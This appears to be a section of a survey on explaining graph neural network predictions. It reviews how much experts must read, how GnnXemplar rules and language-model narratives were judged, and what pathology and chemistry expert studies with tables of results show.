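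A formula can express distance more easily when the nodes at each end have recognisable features. With two variables, it can follow edges outwards one step at a time, so it can state that a molecule contains an NH₂ group and an NO₂ group with no NH₂ group within 20 hops. Such a formula needs up to 20 nested steps and would be much harder to read than a plot of GNAN's distance function showing an abrupt change at 20 hops.

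## What studies of human reviewers show

A formula with 20 nested steps can describe a model accurately without helping a person check its predictions, so researchers have also asked people to judge explanations. Most of these studies cover predictions for single nodes, and most measure which explanations people like rather than what people can do with them.

### How much an expert has to read

Explanations can take a long time to review because there are many of them or each one is large.

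If a model labels 5,000 accounts and an analyst spends two minutes on each explanation, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Now suppose the analyst checks only one account, but every account in the network has ten neighbours. A model with three message-passing layers can use everything within three hops of that account, which is up to

$$1+10+10\cdot9+10\cdot9^2=911\text{ nodes}.$$

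(Each neighbour adds at most nine new nodes, because one of its ten neighbours is the node before it.) At one second per node, the analyst would need 15 minutes just to look at them all.

Limiting the size of explanations makes each one shorter, but reviewers still have 5,000 to read. A single rule for a whole class replaces many explanations, though it can also be long. Faster explainers such as PGExplainer save computing time but don't reduce the time reviewers spend reading.

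Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *From Nodes to Narratives*, measured the size of explanations for two node-level datasets. WikiCS contains linked Wikipedia articles about computer science. "Preserved" is the percentage of nodes that keep the same label when the model receives only the explanation. GSPELL, the researchers' own method, uses a language model.

| Explanation | Cora, nodes | Cora, preserved | WikiCS, nodes | WikiCS, preserved |
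|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target node alone | 1 | 78 | 1 | 72 |
| A random half of the neighbourhood | 19 | 94 | 995 | 93 |
| PGExplainer | 9 | 82 | 296 | 91 |
| GNNExplainer | 18 | 97 | 1,931 | 99 |
| GSPELL | 2 | 87 | 13 | 87 |

On WikiCS, GNNExplainer returned nearly the entire neighbourhood, so its high score means little. A user can set a lower size limit, but a random half of the neighbourhood also preserved most predictions. This suggests that many different subgraphs would preserve the same prediction, and a reader who receives one can't tell how many others there are.

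Subgraphs are also hard to read for reasons other than size. Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024), in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, point out that the same subgraph can look very different in two drawings, which makes explanations hard to compare, and that following many connections is tiring and requires spatial awareness. They built a map and a virtual-reality display to explain predictions about Chicago neighbourhoods, but left testing them with users for later.

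### Why correct node explanations do not explain a graph's label

Even an expert with unlimited time could not always work out a graph-level decision from explanations of the individual nodes. Suppose a model labels each of 100 accounts as suspicious or normal, then labels the whole network as a fraud ring or not. It finds 60 suspicious accounts, and we have a correct explanation for every account.

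One readout might output "fraud ring" if any account is suspicious, and another only if at least half are. Both give the same answer here, but if investigators clear 11 of the suspicious accounts, only the second readout changes its answer. All 100 explanations are the same under either readout because they cover only the steps before it, so they cannot reveal this difference.

With a linear readout, a list of the nodes' contributions would account for the whole score. But the list would have one entry per node, and the reader would need the size and sign of each contribution as well as the reason for each node's label. With a deep readout, the list would leave out joint effects.

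### Text rules or pictures

Armgaan and colleagues designed GnnXemplar to reduce the number of explanations for node-level models. It produces one text rule for each class, based on a few typical nodes called exemplars.

GnnXemplar finds the exemplars by comparing the model's vectors for the training nodes. Node A represents node B if the model gives both the same label and A is among the $k$ nodes closest to B. A greedy search then chooses a fixed number of exemplars that together represent as many nodes as possible. They are guaranteed to represent at least 63 per cent as many nodes as the best possible set of the same size.

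For each exemplar, a language model receives summaries of some nodes that the exemplar represents and some that it does not. Each summary gives the node's features and the mix of predicted classes at each distance, so its length does not depend on how many neighbours the node has. The language model writes a short program to separate the two groups, receives a list of the program's mistakes, and revises it. It then translates the program into plain language. The rule for a class joins the rules for its exemplars with "or".

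One rule for Cora places a paper in the class "Rule Learning" if its text mentions terms such as "inductive logic programming", or if most papers within two citation hops are in that class. The second condition explains one prediction by other predictions, because the model also predicts each neighbour's class.

On eight datasets, the rules agreed with the model on 78 to 93 per cent of test nodes. Coverage was sometimes much lower. On WikiCS, the rules matched only 58 per cent of the nodes that the model placed in a class, so a user would have no explanation for the rest.

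A rule can still expose a model's mistake that would be hard to find by examining one node at a time. In data from a question-and-answer site, inactive users mostly have active neighbours, but GnnXemplar's rule described them as having mostly inactive neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues checked some examples and found that the model also labelled the neighbours inactive. The rule had accurately described a wrong pattern that the model had learned.

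To compare text with pictures, the researchers recruited 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Some were experts on graphs. Each person answered five questions, each time choosing whether they preferred a text rule or one or more subgraphs that explained the same class.

The 60 participants chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of them chose it more often than the picture. The closest result was 36 to 24, on a question where the researchers had deliberately chosen a small, simple subgraph. This suggests the preference depends partly on how complicated the picture is.

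The researchers also removed information about node features from the text, because the pictures could not show it. But they may still have favoured text by instructing participants to consider whether an explanation would apply to all nodes of the class, which a sentence can state directly but a picture of an example cannot.

The study also did not test understanding. Its instructions said there were no right or wrong answers, and participants did not have to predict the model's output or find a mistake. We therefore know that they preferred text, but not whether it helped them.

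Habibi and colleagues describe a study of DrugExplorer, a system that explains predictions about new uses for existing drugs as paths through a network of medical knowledge. The domain experts who tried it wanted more specific details and did not find its abstractions useful or close to how they usually reason. A short summary may therefore save reading time but leave out what an expert needs to judge it.

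### What makes people accept a subgraph

In an earlier study, *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined which properties of a subgraph make people accept it. They considered two. An explanation has high simulatability if it is simple and the model's prediction from the subgraph is close to its prediction from the full graph. It has high counterfactual relevance if removing a small part of the subgraph changes the prediction a lot.

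Let $y$ be the model's prediction on the full graph and $y_S$ its prediction on the subgraph $S$. If $S'$ is what remains after we remove part of $S$, the two measures are

$$\nu(S)=-\big[\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,y_S)+\mathrm{KL}(y_S\,\|\,y)\big],\qquad \mu=\frac{\nu(S)-\nu(S')}{\text{size of the removed part}}.$$

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so $\nu$ is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. If $\nu$ falls from −0.1 to −1.3 when we remove two edges, $\mu$ is 0.6.

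The researchers chose five papers from Cora and made two explanations for each, one with high simulatability and one with low. They analyzed responses from ten people who had experience searching Google Scholar. Each participant saw the full graph, the explanation, and two versions of the explanation with different parts removed, along with the predicted probabilities for each, and rated the explanation on five-point scales.

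People were much more likely to accept explanations with high simulatability. Among those explanations, high counterfactual relevance increased acceptance further. When simulatability was low, acceptance was mixed, and counterfactual relevance made little difference.

The differences were statistically significant, but the 100 ratings for each question came from only ten people and concerned five nodes. Participants could also compare the predicted probabilities directly, without using the subgraph, so their ratings do not show that they could have predicted the model's output themselves, which is what "simulatability" might suggest.

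Liu and colleagues also excluded subgraphs with cycles to avoid circular reasons such as "Alice is a database researcher because she cites Bob, who is one because he cites Alice". GnnXemplar's rules can be circular in this way when they refer to the predicted classes of neighbours.

### Experts and graph-level predictions

Two studies asked experts about graph-level tasks. In the earlier one, *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) turned 4,391 breast tissue images into graphs, with cell nuclei as nodes and edges between nearby nuclei. A three-layer network then classified each image as benign, atypical or malignant.

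These graphs are too large for an expert to inspect node by node. They average 1,468 nuclei, and *Supplementary Material for Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2021) gives an average of 2,521 for malignant tissue. A pathologist who spent two seconds on each nucleus would need 84 minutes for an average malignant image. The researchers therefore examined only the 5 to 50 nuclei that each explainer ranked highest. They also allowed explanations to be disconnected, because the most important nuclei for a whole image may not be next to each other.

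Jaume and colleagues asked three pathologists to rank five concepts instead of rating pictures. The pathologists ranked the size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromatin texture of the nuclei by how useful each is for telling two classes apart. The researchers then measured how strongly each concept differed between classes among the highlighted nuclei, and correlated the results with the pathologists' rankings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

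| Explainer | Benign and malignant | Atypical and malignant | Benign and atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGrad-CAM++ (uses gradients) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.36 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Random nuclei | −0.31 | −0.18 | −0.37 |
| GraphLRP (uses relevance propagation) | −0.49 | −0.23 | −0.15 |

GraphGrad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, but GNNExplainer selected the nuclei that differed most between classes. The correlations are uncertain because each covers only five concepts, so even 0.59 could easily arise by chance. Agreement with pathologists, like agreement with an answer key, does not make an explanation faithful.

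The concepts describe individual nuclei or their spacing, so the comparison could not reveal relationships between distant parts of the tissue. Message passing in this model is also very local, because edges are at most 12.5 micrometres long and three layers reach at most 37.5 micrometres. A square image of average size would be about half a millimetre wide. Distant regions can still interact in the model's deep readout, but a list of highlighted nuclei would not show how they do so.

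The more recent study concerned the solubility of molecules in water. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, designed SEAL, which divides a molecule into fragments such as rings and side chains. It adds up the atom vectors $h_j$ in each fragment $F_i$, converts the total into a contribution, and adds the contributions to a constant $b$:

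$$\hat y=b+\sum_i \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\sum_{j\in F_i}h_j\Big).$$

A training penalty can also reduce the messages that pass between fragments, so that each contribution mostly reflects the fragment itself.

The participants were chemistry experts with at least a master's degree. For each of 19 molecules, they saw nine pictures with about half of the atoms highlighted and chose the one they thought best showed the atoms responsible for increasing solubility. Two of the pictures were random controls, and the experts didn't know which method had produced each picture. SEAL's picture received the most votes for 14 of the 19 molecules.

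Chemists tend to think in fragments, so SEAL may have gained an advantage by highlighting whole fragments instead of scattered atoms. One control highlighted random fragments, which helps separate this effect from the effect of which fragments SEAL chose. But the question was about chemistry, not the model, so a picture that faithfully showed a model relying on the wrong atoms would have lost the comparison.

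The final sum also cannot show a joint effect of two distant fragments, because SEAL adds their contributions separately. That may be acceptable for many properties. On solubility, its error was 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the best ordinary network and 0.49 for a GCN. But Musiał and colleagues acknowledge that many real molecular properties involve long-range interactions between fragments.

Some researchers compare explanations with existing knowledge instead of recruiting reviewers. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) classified breast cancer samples using a network of proteins and checked whether explainers highlighted the neighbourhoods of four known cancer genes. Integrated gradients concentrated importance in these neighbourhoods by a factor of 4 to 11. But saliency, a simpler gradient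 method, was better at ranking them above the rest of the network (AUROC of about 0.6, against 0.3 for integrated gradients).

This kind of check can cover thousands of genes without using an expert's time. But it does not count correct discoveries that are missing from the reference list or show whether a biologist would understand the explanation.

### Explanations written by language models

*GraphXAIN* (2024) introduced a method that uses a language model to turn the subgraphs and feature scores from any explainer into a short narrative. In a survey of machine-learning researchers and practitioners, adding these narratives to GNNExplainer's output improved ratings on all eight dimensions, including understandability, trustworthiness and satisfaction. Ninety-five per cent of participants considered the method a valuable addition.

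These results concern how people perceived the explanations. Higher trust is an improvement only when the explanation is correct, and if GNNExplainer selects the wrong subgraph, a well-written narrative may make the mistake more convincing.

GSPELL is designed to use more information from the graph neural network. It converts the network's node vectors into input for a language model, which also receives each node's text. The language model then classifies each neighbour by whether it supports the prediction, and GSPELL builds a subgraph from the supporting nodes. Baghershahi and colleagues argue that the inputs and the predicted label are not enough to identify these nodes, because a different model could have produced the same label for other reasons.

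Raters whom the paper describes as experts scored explanations from GSPELL and GNNExplainer on ten node classification tasks. On Cora, GSPELL scored higher on seven of eight dimensions but lower on insightfulness. On a network of Amazon products, it scored lower on five of the eight. The two methods' averages never differed by more than half a point, and most standard deviations were above one, so the ratings do not clearly favour either method.

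Tests on the model raise a more serious concern. Removing the nodes that GSPELL called supporting lowered the model's accuracy on Cora by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the same number of random nodes. But removing the nodes that GSPELL called opposing lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. If those nodes had really counted against the predictions, removing them should not have hurt accuracy. The opposing group may have contained more nodes, which could explain part of the fall. Someone reading only the narrative would not know about this problem.

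GSPELL is also poorly suited to combinations of distant nodes. When a neighbourhood is large, it gives the nodes to the language model in separate batches to reduce invented details, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits its overall view. It also takes 31 to 77 seconds per node on the four datasets they timed. At 31 seconds each, 5,000 explanations would take about 43 hours to compute, not counting the time to read them.

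*Improving Molecular Property Prediction in Small Language Models Using Graph-based Tools* (2026) uses small language models to put explanations of molecular properties, which are graph-level predictions, into words. A written explanation could describe a count or a combination of distant groups more easily than a highlighted subgraph could, but it can do so reliably only if the method behind it has measured that count or combination.

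### Preference and performance

To find out whether explanations help, researchers need to give people a task with a correct answer. *LLM4Trust* (2026) describes such a test on a network in which people rate how much they trust one another. Participants answered 12 questions about how much one person trusts another, with and without an explanation from a language model. The researchers hid the model's answer and recorded the participants' accuracy and confidence.

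An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, so it is important to measure both. But the study's questions concern pairs of people, and its model is a language model rather than a graph neural network. The correct answers come from the dataset, so the design tests whether an explanation helps people solve the problem, not whether it helps them predict the model's behavior or notice its errors.

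None of these studies tested whether people understand long-range explanations of graph-level predictions. Participants in the breast cancer and solubility studies considered whole-graph labels, but the explanations highlighted individual nuclei, atoms or fragments.

A direct test could use a model whose prediction depends on two chemical groups being far apart. Some chemists would see a highlighted subgraph, others a list of interactions, and others a written rule. They would then predict how the model's output changes when one group moves or disappears. Comparing their accuracy would show whether the more complex explanations are worth the effort of reading.

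### When an expert has to act on one node

Local explanations make the most sense when the decision concerns one node. A fraud analyst deciding whether to freeze an account needs to know which transactions and contacts made the model flag it. A subgraph identifies specific accounts to investigate, while a rule for the whole class may not apply to the flagged account.

Measurements on Cora suggest that such explanations can be short, since two nodes were enough, on average, to preserve most predictions. In a message-passing network without global connections, the analyst can also ignore everything outside the receptive field.

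An analyst can also keep the number of explanations manageable by reviewing only cases that require action. If the model flags 50 of the 5,000 accounts, reviewing them at two minutes each takes 100 minutes instead of 167 hours. However, the analyst would not find fraudulent accounts that the model missed, or a mistaken pattern like the one in the question-and-answer data, which only became clear from a rule about many users.
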